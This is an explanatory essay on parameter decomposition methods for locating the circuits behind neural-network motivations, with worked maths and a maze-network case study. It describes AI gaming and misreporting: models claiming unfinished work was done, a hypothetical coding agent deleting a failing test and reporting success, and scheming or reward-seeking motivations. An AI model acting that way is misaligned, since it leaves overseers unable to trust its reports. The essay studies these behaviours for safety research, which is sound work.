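# Parameter decomposition as a way to find the circuits behind a neural network's motivations

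## Weights, activations and circuits in a neural network

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network's weights into simple pieces, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. Weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. The first method, from January 2025, worked only on toy networks. By spring 2026, researchers had applied a successor to a complete but very small language model. If the pieces correspond to real mechanisms, researchers might be able to use these methods to find a model's motivations, in the loose sense of the mechanisms that make it pursue one outcome rather than another.

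### What a weight matrix does

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To do this, it turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and transforms that vector many times. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they vary with the prompt. It computes them using weights, which are the same for every prompt and are arranged in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). The most common step is to multiply an activation vector x by a weight matrix W, which gives a new vector y = Wx.

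The 2-by-2 matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2) turns the input x = (2, 1) into the output y = (12, 4), since 3·2 + 6·1 = 12 and 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. It is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, because it is the product of two vectors, u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2). Each entry is one number from u times one number from v. Multiplying x by this matrix is therefore the same as taking the dot product of v with x, here 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, and then multiplying u by the result, which gives 4·(3, 1) = (12, 4). Interpretability researchers say that such a matrix reads the direction v and writes the direction u. The output always lies along u, and the input affects only its size and sign. For x = (2, −1), the dot product is zero, so the output is zero.

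Most weight matrices do more than this, but every one is a sum of rank-one pieces. That sum is not unique. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns its input unchanged, splits into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It also splits into a piece that reads and writes the direction (1, 1) and a piece that does the same for (1, −1). *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses. Choosing the pieces requires a further criterion. The standard method, singular value decomposition, never yields more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) objects that this rules out mechanisms in superposition, where a network fits more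 computations into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

### Attention and MLP layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers that each add to it. MLP layers process information within a position, and attention layers move information between positions, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic put it.

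An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. One common function sets negative entries to zero, so a neuron contributes only on inputs that make its entry positive.

An attention layer has four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose dot products determine how strongly the current position draws on each earlier one. The value and output matrices determine what information the layer takes from those positions and where in the residual stream it writes that information. The layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. For example, a model continuing "the princess lost" makes its prediction at "lost", but the information that favors "her" over "his" is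 one word earlier, at "princess", so some attention layer has to move it to "lost".

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is the most advanced parameter decomposition study on a full language model trained from scratch. The model has four layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, 3,072 neurons per MLP layer and six attention heads per attention layer. Its 24 weight matrices hold about 28 million weights, not counting the table that converts tokens to vectors and back. A frontier model is thousands of times larger. Even this small model has 28 million weights but only 768 residual-stream numbers per position at any given depth. In *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) give this difference in dimension as a good reason why most interpretability work has studied activations.

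### Ablation, KL divergence and circuits

The basic experiment in this field is ablation, which means removing part of a network to see whether the output changes. Ablation can be total, with the part set to zero, or partial, with the part shrunk. Suppose the rank-one matrix above is one piece of a larger sum. Deleting it subtracts (12, 4) from the output when the input is (2, 1), and changes nothing when the input is (2, −1). Whether a part matters therefore depends on the input, and parameter decomposition relies on that fact. Braun and colleagues give the example of a model that knows the sky is blue. If a single mechanism stores that fact, perhaps spread over many neurons and layers, then removing it should change the output on prompts that require the fact and on no others.

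The usual measure of how much an ablation changes a model's output is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P be the intact model's probabilities for the next token and Q those of the ablated model. The divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of P · ln(P/Q). Suppose the intact model gives "her" 0.8 and "his" 0.2, and after an ablation each gets 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be about 0.83 if the ablation had swapped the two probabilities, and zero if it had changed nothing. The measure compares the ablated model with the intact one rather than with the correct answer, so it suits the aim of explaining the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

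A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers look for circuits by treating the network as a graph, with its parts as nodes and a link wherever one part feeds another, and then using interventions such as ablation to extract the subgraph that performs the computation (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, 2025). In the princess sentence, the circuit that favours "her" has two recognisable pathways, according to *Paper Summary* (2026), a short account of the Bushnaq study by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it. One pathway carries a signal of femaleness forward from "princess" through attention, and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of object pronouns such as "her".

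All of this requires a list of parts. Braun and colleagues point out that earlier circuit research mostly took its parts from the architecture, using neurons, attention heads or whole MLP layers. These are poor units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from many laboratories and universities, collects evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations appear to spread over more than one layer.

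### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The most popular remedy has been to learn better units from the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network with one hidden layer. It takes in an activation vector from the model under study and is trained to reproduce that vector while keeping all but a few of its hidden units at zero. Because it has far more hidden units than the vector has entries, it can use separate units for concepts that the model stores in overlapping directions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a unit and try to name the concept.

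A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers developed transcoders because a sparse autoencoder describes the activations themselves and doesn't give a general account of how the layer acts across inputs, as Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Transcoders can be large, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 hidden units for each MLP layer. Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder produces a "replacement model". Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) follows individual computational steps through a replacement model for an 18-layer language model.

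### The complaints that led to weights

Much of the criticism of these methods comes from people who were building the alternative, first at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later at Goodfire. That is no reason to dismiss it, but some of the criticisms are stronger than others.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary of units is trained on the same activations and a single unit, such as one for cats, gives way to narrower ones, such as units for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (2025) objects that bigger autoencoders describe a model at ever finer resolution without converging on a true list of parts. Braun and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a layer that applies a single linear map to some space of activations. The layer does only one thing, but a transcoder can describe it with more and more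 narrow units as the transcoder is enlarged. They argue that parts that must add up to the layer's actual weights can't be subdivided endlessly in this way. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem, and someone who only wants to know which concepts a model represents may not mind having them at several resolutions.

A related complaint is that the dictionaries don't explain the geometry of features. In one autoencoder, the unit for Einstein points in a similar direction to units for physics, Germany and famous people, and a method that treats units as separate items doesn't explain why. Braun and colleagues conjecture that the Einstein direction is similar to the physics direction because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to anything in that direction, in which case the explanation would be found in the weights. The idea is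 plausible, but they don't test it.

Chughtai and Bushnaq go further and argue that activations contain structure the model never uses. In their clearest example, a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four units will learn one unit per combination, because then only one unit is active at a time, whereas separate units for colour and shape would need two. The learned units describe the data neatly but don't show how the model uses it. One commenter on the essay replied that little is lost, because red square and red circle together cover everything red, so adding up their downstream effects gives the effect of red. Chughtai and Bushnaq conceded in the discussion that they had no decisive argument. They maintain that a decomposition has to draw on information about what the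 model does with its activations, and grant that transcoders already do this to some extent.

The most practically important complaint about transcoders is that they compute a different kind of function from the MLP layers they replace, and their units correspond to no particular weights. Bushnaq and colleagues say this makes it hard to turn an explanation into a precise edit of the model, and hard to predict whether the explanation will hold on a kind of input other than the one it was fitted to. Such replacements are also inexact. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million units into GPT-4 degraded the model's predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. However, Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be written as a special case of parameter decomposition, so the two approaches are less sharply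 divided than the criticism suggests.

Attention layers were long the weakest spot of activation-based methods. Sharkey and colleagues considered it unclear how to apply sparse dictionaries to representations spread across several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues made the same criticism in 2026, when it was less justified. In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues had presented a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features, calling it "a major missing piece" of their earlier method. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits by working out why each head attends where it does. The remaining advantage of decomposing weights is that the same procedure works on query matrices as on any other matrix, without adaptation.

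### What parameter decomposition is for

Parameter decomposition aims to split all of a network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights. On any one input, a few parts should be enough to produce the output, and removing the others, wholly or partly, should have little effect. The parts should also be as simple as possible, which in recent methods means building them from rank-one matrices. Parts that are needed together on many inputs are candidates for a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes networks are modular enough to be decomposed this way, and that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks.

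Researchers interested in a model's motivations might study its weights because the weights hold everything that training put there, including what a given prompt does not bring out. Goodfire compares studying activations to reading a program's runtime variables without seeing its source code. While a model answers a question about cooking, its weights still encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France. They may also encode a disposition to cheat on tests or to please the model's examiners that does not affect the answer and leaves no clear trace in the activations. Goodfire lists as an open question whether researchers can identify the weights that implement safety-relevant behaviour.

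The advantage has limits. Existing methods learn which parts are necessary by running the network on a large body of text, so they can't find a mechanism that the text never activates, because ablating it has no effect. Isolating a rarely triggered disposition therefore requires inputs that trigger it. Another commenter on the Chughtai and Bushnaq essay argued that the same weights could be safe when applied to one problem and unsafe when applied to another. Knowing that a circuit separates A from B is of little use for safety without knowing what A and B are, which requires examining the inputs and the activations they produce.

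## What a motivation would be inside a network

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm changes the weights to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. This strengthens whatever inside the model produced those actions. If a coding model passes a test by copying the expected answer into its program, the change may strengthen a narrow habit of copying answers, a general tendency to look for ways of scoring well, or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

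### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built his behavioral selection model on this process and summarises the model in *Fitness-Seekers*. In the model, patterns inside the network compete for influence over what the network does, and a pattern gains influence when training reinforces the actions it promotes. A motivation is a pattern that votes for actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. This metaphor of voting has a fairly literal counterpart in a transformer. The layers' combined additions to the residual stream determine a score for every possible next token, so one part of the network can raise the score of a token that another part lowers.

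This definition does not require a coherent long-term goal. The outcome can be as immediate as a passing test, the pattern can be active only on coding tasks, and other patterns can override it. The network also doesn't have to reason its way to each action. Mallen notes that a model could store most of the reasoning in advance and act as though it wanted the outcome. But the pattern does have to be sensitive to the outcome. A pattern that copies expected answers is a poor candidate for a motivation if it keeps copying when that no longer makes the test pass, and a better one if it switches to deleting the test.

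Mallen sorts motivations by where the outcomes they aim for fall in a chain of causes. An action earns reward, the reward reinforces the pattern behind the action, and the pattern then has influence over the deployed model, which has further consequences. Fitness-seekers pursue the influence itself or something shortly before it in the chain, such as reward. Schemers pursue a further consequence, such as long-term power, and treat influence as a means to it. A model may also have a kludge of patterns instead of a single aim, with each pattern aiming for something earlier in the chain and all of them together producing high-scoring behaviour.

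Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can behave almost identically in training, which is one reason to examine the mechanism. A kludge should appear in a decomposition as many components, each needed in a different kind of situation. A fitness-seeker should have one component, or a few, needed across many kinds of task. A schemer would need extra machinery to check whether scoring well still serves its goal. In training it always does, so Mallen suspects that this machinery would weaken as training continued. A decomposition based on training-like inputs might miss the machinery for the same reason.

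Some fitness-seekers would be hard to tell apart even from the inside. In basic reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens the action at step t in proportion to its return,

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor. One pattern might aim at the return on its own action, and another at the reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, and in that case, leaving discounting aside, the two quantities are equal. The two patterns would favour the same actions throughout training, and ablating either would have the same effect. Only a task with rewards at several steps could reveal which quantity a component serves.

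One reader of the essay doubted that a general motivation is any easier to learn than a kludge, because "do well on evaluations" is a very small part of knowing how to act, and the model has to learn the rest either way. The objection has some force, so the kludge should be taken seriously as a description of real models.

### Many small drives

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values, describes something close to a kludge. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarizes it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In this theory, values are influences on decisions, called "shards". Past rewards build them up, and particular contexts activate them. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought of telling a joke.

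*Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, explains how shards grow by linking up. A baby that has learned to eat a red lollipop in clear view may cry at random and find that a lollipop comes closer. The reward then strengthens the crying as well as the eating. A later assessment with the same main title adds that the account might apply to AI, since developers often train AI by reinforcement too.

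If shard theory does apply, a decomposition should find many components relevant to motivation, with different ones active in different contexts. Parameter decomposition is well suited to finding such components. However, the theory does not specify how to recognise a shard among the weights, or how many weights one would take up.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, gives a related account of recent models, based mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets several operations overlap. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It described this as an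 "additive approach" that kept the program compatible with earlier code. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed.

Greenblatt calls the underlying disposition apparent-success-seeking, a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it comes mostly from a mixture of narrower motivations and heuristics that did well in training, such as skipping the parts of a task most likely to go visibly wrong, rather than from one coherent aim. He also labels the category speculative. His tasks were unusually difficult, and he concedes that in many of his examples he can't tell whether the cause was a lack of ability or a misdirected drive. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen likewise calls current misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", though he thinks it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

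If Greenblatt is right, removing any one component would stop the overselling in only some situations. A general component for apparent success, if there is one, would have to affect behaviour across tasks as different as fixing code and writing up an experiment.

### One agent, or no location at all

In 2026 a comment on an online forum connected these ideas with parameter decomposition. The commenter suggested that models may have short-sighted circuits for cheating on tasks, seeking apparent success and producing the mannerisms that automated graders reward. Other circuits would have a longer range, perhaps including those behind helpful and honest behaviour. The extent to which the short-sighted circuits prevail would depend on the scope of the task. The commenter also suggested that parameter decomposition might be a scalable way to identify such circuits. The comment is a conjecture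 of a few sentences, with no experiment to support it.

The division may not be this clean. A pattern that seeks reward in the current episode and one that seeks it in all later episodes would need the same knowledge of what graders reward and the same skill in obtaining it. They might differ only in whether the model counts just this run as itself or every copy of the same weights. If so, a decomposition would find a single circuit for seeking reward, with a small part that sets which episodes it covers.

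The same commenter also suggested that a model may be closer to a single agent, with preference circuits as its subsystems. If so, a decomposition should find shared machinery for understanding the situation and making plans, with smaller preference components feeding into it. Ablating a preference component would change the goals of the model's plans, while ablating the shared machinery would damage plans of every kind. This separation would make it easier to edit a motivation.

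A motivation could also be a disposition of the whole system, with no location of its own. A route planner that minimises travel time can appear to avoid town centres because they are slow, even though no line of its code mentions them. Similarly, a model's tendency to please might result from how it processes requests, the information it encodes about people and how it composes text, without any part being devoted to pleasing. Researchers can study motivation without settling whether it has a location. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the practice of psychology and examines what models report about their motivation and whether those reports relate to their choices, effort and performance.

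If the whole-system view is right, removing a few components will change little, and removing enough to change the outcome a model pursues will damage much else. But failing to find a small set of components that switches the outcome without damaging the model's abilities is weak evidence for this view. The search could also fail because the network holds several redundant copies of the motivation, or because the decomposition split the network in the wrong places.

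### Telling a motivation from an ability, a belief or a style

Many ablations change a model's behavior without changing its motivations. A model that loses its knowledge of Python will stop cheating on Python tests, but it will also stop writing Python, so it has lost an ability. If a model stops deleting tests because it now expects an inspection, its beliefs have changed, and it may be pursuing the same outcome as before. An ablation can also change only a model's style. Greenblatt noticed that reports on unfinished work often included long lists of achievements and neat checkmarks. Removing the component that produces checkmarks would leave a plainer report that is just as misleading.

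A component is relevant to motivation if removing or changing it alters which outcome the model pursues but leaves the model's relevant abilities largely intact. Testing this requires a situation where two outcomes call for different actions. Changing the component should move the model from one outcome towards the other. The model should still be able to reach either outcome when a user plainly asks for it, and it should still give the same answers about the facts of the situation. The shift should also persist when the actions that lead to each outcome change, because otherwise the component may control only a single habit.

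Greenblatt's experience hints that belief and motivation can be separate in this way. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. The knowledge was available, but something else seems to have kept it out of the model's earlier report. He cautions that the model may not have been clearly aware of it while writing.

### A coding agent with a failing test

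Suppose a coding agent must make a program pass its tests, and one test fails because of a real bug. The agent has time for only one more step. It can try to fix the bug, with a 60% chance of success, or it can delete the test and report that all tests pass. A check of the test files, which happens with probability p, would expose the deletion. A successful fix or an undetected deletion earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

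An agent that wants working code tries the repair whatever the value of p, because deleting the test can't fix the bug. An agent that wants reward compares the expected reward for a repair, 0.6, with the expected reward for deletion, 1 − p, and deletes the test if p is below 0.4. An agent that wants to appear successful makes the same comparison if a check would expose the deletion to the people it is trying to impress. Varying p therefore distinguishes the agent that wants working code from the other two. To distinguish those two from each other, an experimenter has to vary who does the checking and whether the result affects the reward.

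| Situation | Wants working code | Wants to appear successful | Wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check (p = 0) | Tries the repair | Deletes the test | Deletes the test |
| Check unlikely (p = 0.2) | Tries the repair | Deletes the test | Deletes the test |
| Check likely (p = 0.7) | Tries the repair | Tries the repair | Tries the repair |
| Check certain (p = 1) | Tries the repair and reports any failure | Tries the repair and plays down any failure | Tries the repair and reports whatever the grader rewards |
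| An automatic check sets the reward, but nobody sees the result | Tries the repair | Deletes the test | Tries the repair |
| A person checks, but only after the reward is final | Tries the repair | Tries the repair | Deletes the test |

Outside training, the reward column is the least certain. Mallen thinks it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do when it sees no reward to seek, but that it may well act as if it were still in training.

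An agent that wants working code might also delete a test legitimately, because the test itself is wrong, and would then say that it had done so. Another agent might avoid failed tests without pursuing any outcome. Greenblatt saw models dismiss failing tests as timeouts and avoid running a program from end to end, and he guesses that training had linked failing tests with low reward. An agent with only this learned aversion might delete the test even when a check was certain. It would fit none of the three columns, and the component behind its behaviour would be a narrow heuristic of the kind a kludge contains.

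The most useful rows for a decomposition are those in which the agents act differently. Ablating a component behind the pursuit of apparent success should shift an agent's choices from that column towards another, without making it a worse programmer. When a check is certain, all three agents attempt the repair, so an ablation there would reveal little about which motivation caused the choice.

### The maze-solving network

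Turner, who helped develop shard theory, supervised an early attempt to find and alter a goal inside a trained network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to it and sometimes toward the top-right corner instead.

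The team looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two destinations. Three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, as shard theory would suggest. The improvement of 11 percentage points supports some dependence on context but leaves many choices unexplained.

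About halfway through the network, the team found that 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze, and these 11 had high values where the cheese was. The team then replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. The network's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze.

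Editing the channels gave only partial control over where the network went. The team scored how readily it went straight to a chosen square, and on 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms the team had not found. A researcher who had ablated only the 11 channels might have wrongly concluded that cheese-seeking has no specific location in the network.

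These channels look more like a belief than a motivation under the test for a motivation-relevant component. A mouse with edited channels still heads for cheese but is misinformed about where the cheese is. A reader asked on a forum why one of the channels should count as part of a motivation when it might only encode the cheese's location. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers' informal write-up, describes the channels as inputs to goal-oriented circuits, so the circuits themselves still have to be found.

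Two other edits come somewhat closer to isolating a motivation. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to steer the mouse to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding that one drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. The two successful edits could be combined without interfering with each other, which suggests that the two goals rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. However, both vectors came from changes to the network's input, and the team found that subtracting the cheese vector often amounted to hiding the cheese. The edits also changed activations, so they did not identify the weights that make the network steer toward the cheese's location.

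*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later extended the maze study to an agent with several targets. It found that regions of strongly negative activation mark the places of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects the items there. The agent had not developed specialised channels for its targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe the mechanism a network uses to plan its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. Planning is an ability rather than a motivation, since a network could in principle use the same planner to reach the cheese or the corner.

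## How a network's weights are split into components

A network's weights can be split in many ways, and finding the weights behind a behaviour such as steering towards cheese requires choosing among them. Parameter decomposition narrows the choice by listing the properties that good parts would have and defining a numerical penalty, called a loss, for lacking each one. A computer then starts from arbitrary parts and adjusts them, much as training adjusts a network, until the total loss stops falling. Largely the same researchers developed three such methods: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) later that year, and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in April 2026.

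### Four demands on the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues turn the aims of parameter decomposition into four requirements: the parts add up to the network's weights, the network needs only a few of them on any one input, those few are enough no matter which of the others are removed, and each part is as simple as possible. Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single part, and the method would not have to split it.

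The requirement that each input use few parts largely determines which split is chosen. Take the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), which doubles the first number of its input and triples the second. One split separates the diagonal entries into part A, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and part B, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). A produces the whole output (2, 0) on the input (1, 0), and B produces the whole output (0, 3) on the input (0, 1). The other part produces zero in each case, so each of these inputs needs only one part.

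Another split has a part C with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0) and a part D with rows (0, −1) and (0, 3). Like A and B, C and D are rank-one matrices that add up to the original matrix. On (1, 0), C produces (2, 0) and D produces (0, 0), so only C is needed. On (0, 1), C produces (1, 0) and D produces (−1, 3), so both are needed to give the correct output (0, 3). This split needs an average of 1.5 parts per input, against 1 for the diagonal split, so a method that minimises the number of needed parts will select the diagonal one.

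That preference depends on the inputs. If the network only ever received (1, 0) and (1, −2), C alone would handle (1, 0) and D alone would handle (1, −2), while the diagonal split would need both of its parts for (1, −2), so the two averages would swap. A decomposition therefore describes how a network works on the data the researchers ran through it, and different data could lead to different parts.

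### Removing parts in any combination

Suppose one component adds 5 to a number in the output and another subtracts 5 from it. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tested removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once could dismiss them both. But removing just one shifts the number by 5, so both count as important if unneeded components must be removable in any combination.

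Bushnaq and colleagues justify the stricter test with a sham decomposition that passes the laxer one. For each input in the training data, it has a simple component that reproduces the network's output on that input and is labeled important only on that input. It also has one more component, labeled unimportant everywhere, that equals whatever makes the total match the real weights. The components add up correctly, and each input needs only one of them. But anyone could invent them without looking inside the network. They amount to a lookup table of the training data, which explains nothing about how the network computes its outputs and doesn't extend to new inputs.

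The same 2-by-2 matrix shows how the stricter test rules out the sham split. For the input (1, 1), the correct output is (2, 3), and an invented part with rows (2, 0) and (3, 0) produces it. For (1, 0), the correct output is (2, 0), and an invented part with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) produces it. The sham split needs only one part for each input, while the diagonal split needs two for (1, 1), so the sham split scores better on the number of parts needed. But the part invented for (1, 1) is supposedly unimportant on (1, 0), so leaving it in should not change the output. With both invented parts left in, the output for (1, 0) is (4, 3) instead of (2, 0).

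Strictness also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one prompt and another set does so for a second prompt, the two sets together should account for both outputs. Tracing a single motivation across many tasks depends on this property, because otherwise each explanation could apply only to its own prompt.

### APD: gradients and a second forward pass

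Braun and colleagues introduced APD, in which every component has a value for every weight in the network, so a component can span several layers. At each training step, APD runs the original network on a batch of inputs and computes gradients, which measure how much the output would change per small change in each weight. It uses these gradients to estimate each component's attribution, or how much the component contributes to the output on a given input. Measuring attributions exactly would require a separate run for every combination of removed components.

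APD then selects the components with the highest attributions, up to a fixed number for the whole batch, and adds up those selected for input x to get a reduced set of weights κ(x). The network processes the input a second time using only these weights. Writing θ for the original weights, f(x | θ) for the output they give and D for a measure of difference such as squared error, the minimality loss is

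L_minimality = D( f(x | θ), f(x | κ(x)) ).

Reducing this loss trains the components so that a few of them can reproduce the network's output on each input. Some experiments also compared activations inside the network, because the second pass could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

A faithfulness loss makes the components P₁, P₂, … add up to the original weights. It is the average, over all weights i, of the squared error:

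L_faithfulness = mean of (θᵢ − Σ_c P_c,ᵢ)².

Without it, the components could form another network that merely behaves like the original. A simplicity loss keeps each selected component from sprawling:

L_simplicity = Σ_c Σ_l,m |λ_c,l,m|^p, with p between 0 and 1.

The λ's are the singular values of component c's matrix in layer l, the strengths of the rank-one pieces that singular value decomposition splits the matrix into. With p = 0.5, one piece of strength 1 adds a penalty of 1, while two pieces of strength 0.5 add a total of about 1.4. The loss is therefore lower for components that consist of few pieces in few layers.

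Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose true mechanisms they believed they knew. The simplest was the toy model of superposition, which takes in five numbers, compresses them into two dimensions and is trained to recover them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b is a vector of fixed offsets. Usually only a few of the five inputs are non-zero. The matrix W has five columns, one for each input, which form a pentagon. When only the third input is non-zero, only the third column has an effect that survives the ReLU, so the five columns are natural candidates for the mechanisms. Singular value decomposition could find at most two components, because W maps the inputs into only two dimensions.

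APD found all five columns. Its components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would mean identical directions), but were on average only 0.893 times as long. With 40 inputs represented in ten dimensions, the cosine similarity was 0.996 and the length ratio was 0.935. The team suspected that a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses shortened the components. Training was also brittle in the five-input case, and succeeded only after the team changed which network the attributions came from.

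The test of "compressed computation" used a network with one MLP layer of 50 neurons, which had to compute yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. Giving each neuron its own function would compute 50 of the functions perfectly but leave the other 50 with no neuron. The trained network did better by spreading each function across several neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions that used roughly the same neurons as the network did. When half of the components were removed at a time, the error rose only a little if the components for the inputs that were present were kept, and much more if they weren't. Some components also helped compute a second function, so removing an apparently irrelevant one sometimes raised the error.

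Finally, the team split the 50 neurons between two successive layers. APD again found components for the individual functions, now spanning both layers, although more of them combined two functions. This result matters for motivations because nothing suggests that a motivation would be confined to one layer.

APD was impractical for larger networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, so splitting the later language model's 28 million weights into 10,000 components would have required storing 280 billion numbers. The researchers also had to guess in advance how many components to select, and the results were very sensitive to the guess. On some batches, this number exceeded the number of functions in use, so APD spread one function's work over several components.

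The gradients were another weak point because they measure the effect of small changes, and an ablation is a large one. When an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token, small changes barely affect where it attends. The gradient can then be close to zero even for a component whose removal would shift the head's attention to other tokens.

### SPD: learned importance and random masks

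Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size components with subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, with a reading direction v_c and a writing direction u_c, and the pieces approximately add up to the matrix:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

For a weight matrix of 768 by 3,072, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to specify, rather than 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Every subcomponent is already as simple as a matrix can be, so SPD has no loss term for simplicity. However, SPD splits up any mechanism that consists of several subcomponents, whether they are in one matrix or several, and someone has to group them afterwards.

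SPD also replaces gradient attributions with a learned prediction. Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. It should be possible to remove any fraction of the subcomponent up to 1 − g without changing the output, which means any amount at g = 0, up to 5% at g = 0.95, and none at g = 1. A tiny network attached to each subcomponent predicts g from a single number, the dot product of the subcomponent's reading direction with the current activations.

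To test the predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore falls somewhere between g_c and 1. The network runs with the masked weights W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, and a stochastic reconstruction loss measures how far its output departs from the original. Each training step uses one random draw, and over many steps the draws cover a wide range of combinations. For the pair that adds and subtracts 5, if both had g = 0, the random masks would shift the output by about 1.7 on average. Training would then push both values of g up to 1. The researchers added a version of the loss that masks one matrix at a time, because masking everything at once gives a noisy signal.

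Training for reconstruction alone has a trivial solution, which is to predict g = 1 for every subcomponent and remove nothing. An importance penalty, the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, rules this out because every nonzero g adds to the loss. Each mask is a random number above g rather than g itself. Bushnaq and colleagues found in their 2026 work that training with g as the mask gives almost perfect reconstruction without the subcomponents having to capture more of the network's real computation. Random masks leave less room for this, since the subcomponents have to work at many mask values.

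A part can have an importance of 1 even if removing it alone would not change the output. As Bushnaq and colleagues note in the SPD paper, networks sometimes compensate for the loss of a part. If either of two parts is enough alone, marking just one as important satisfies the definition, and it can be either one. So if a model has two interchangeable copies of a motivation, the decomposition could mark only one as important, and ablating that copy would leave the behaviour intact.

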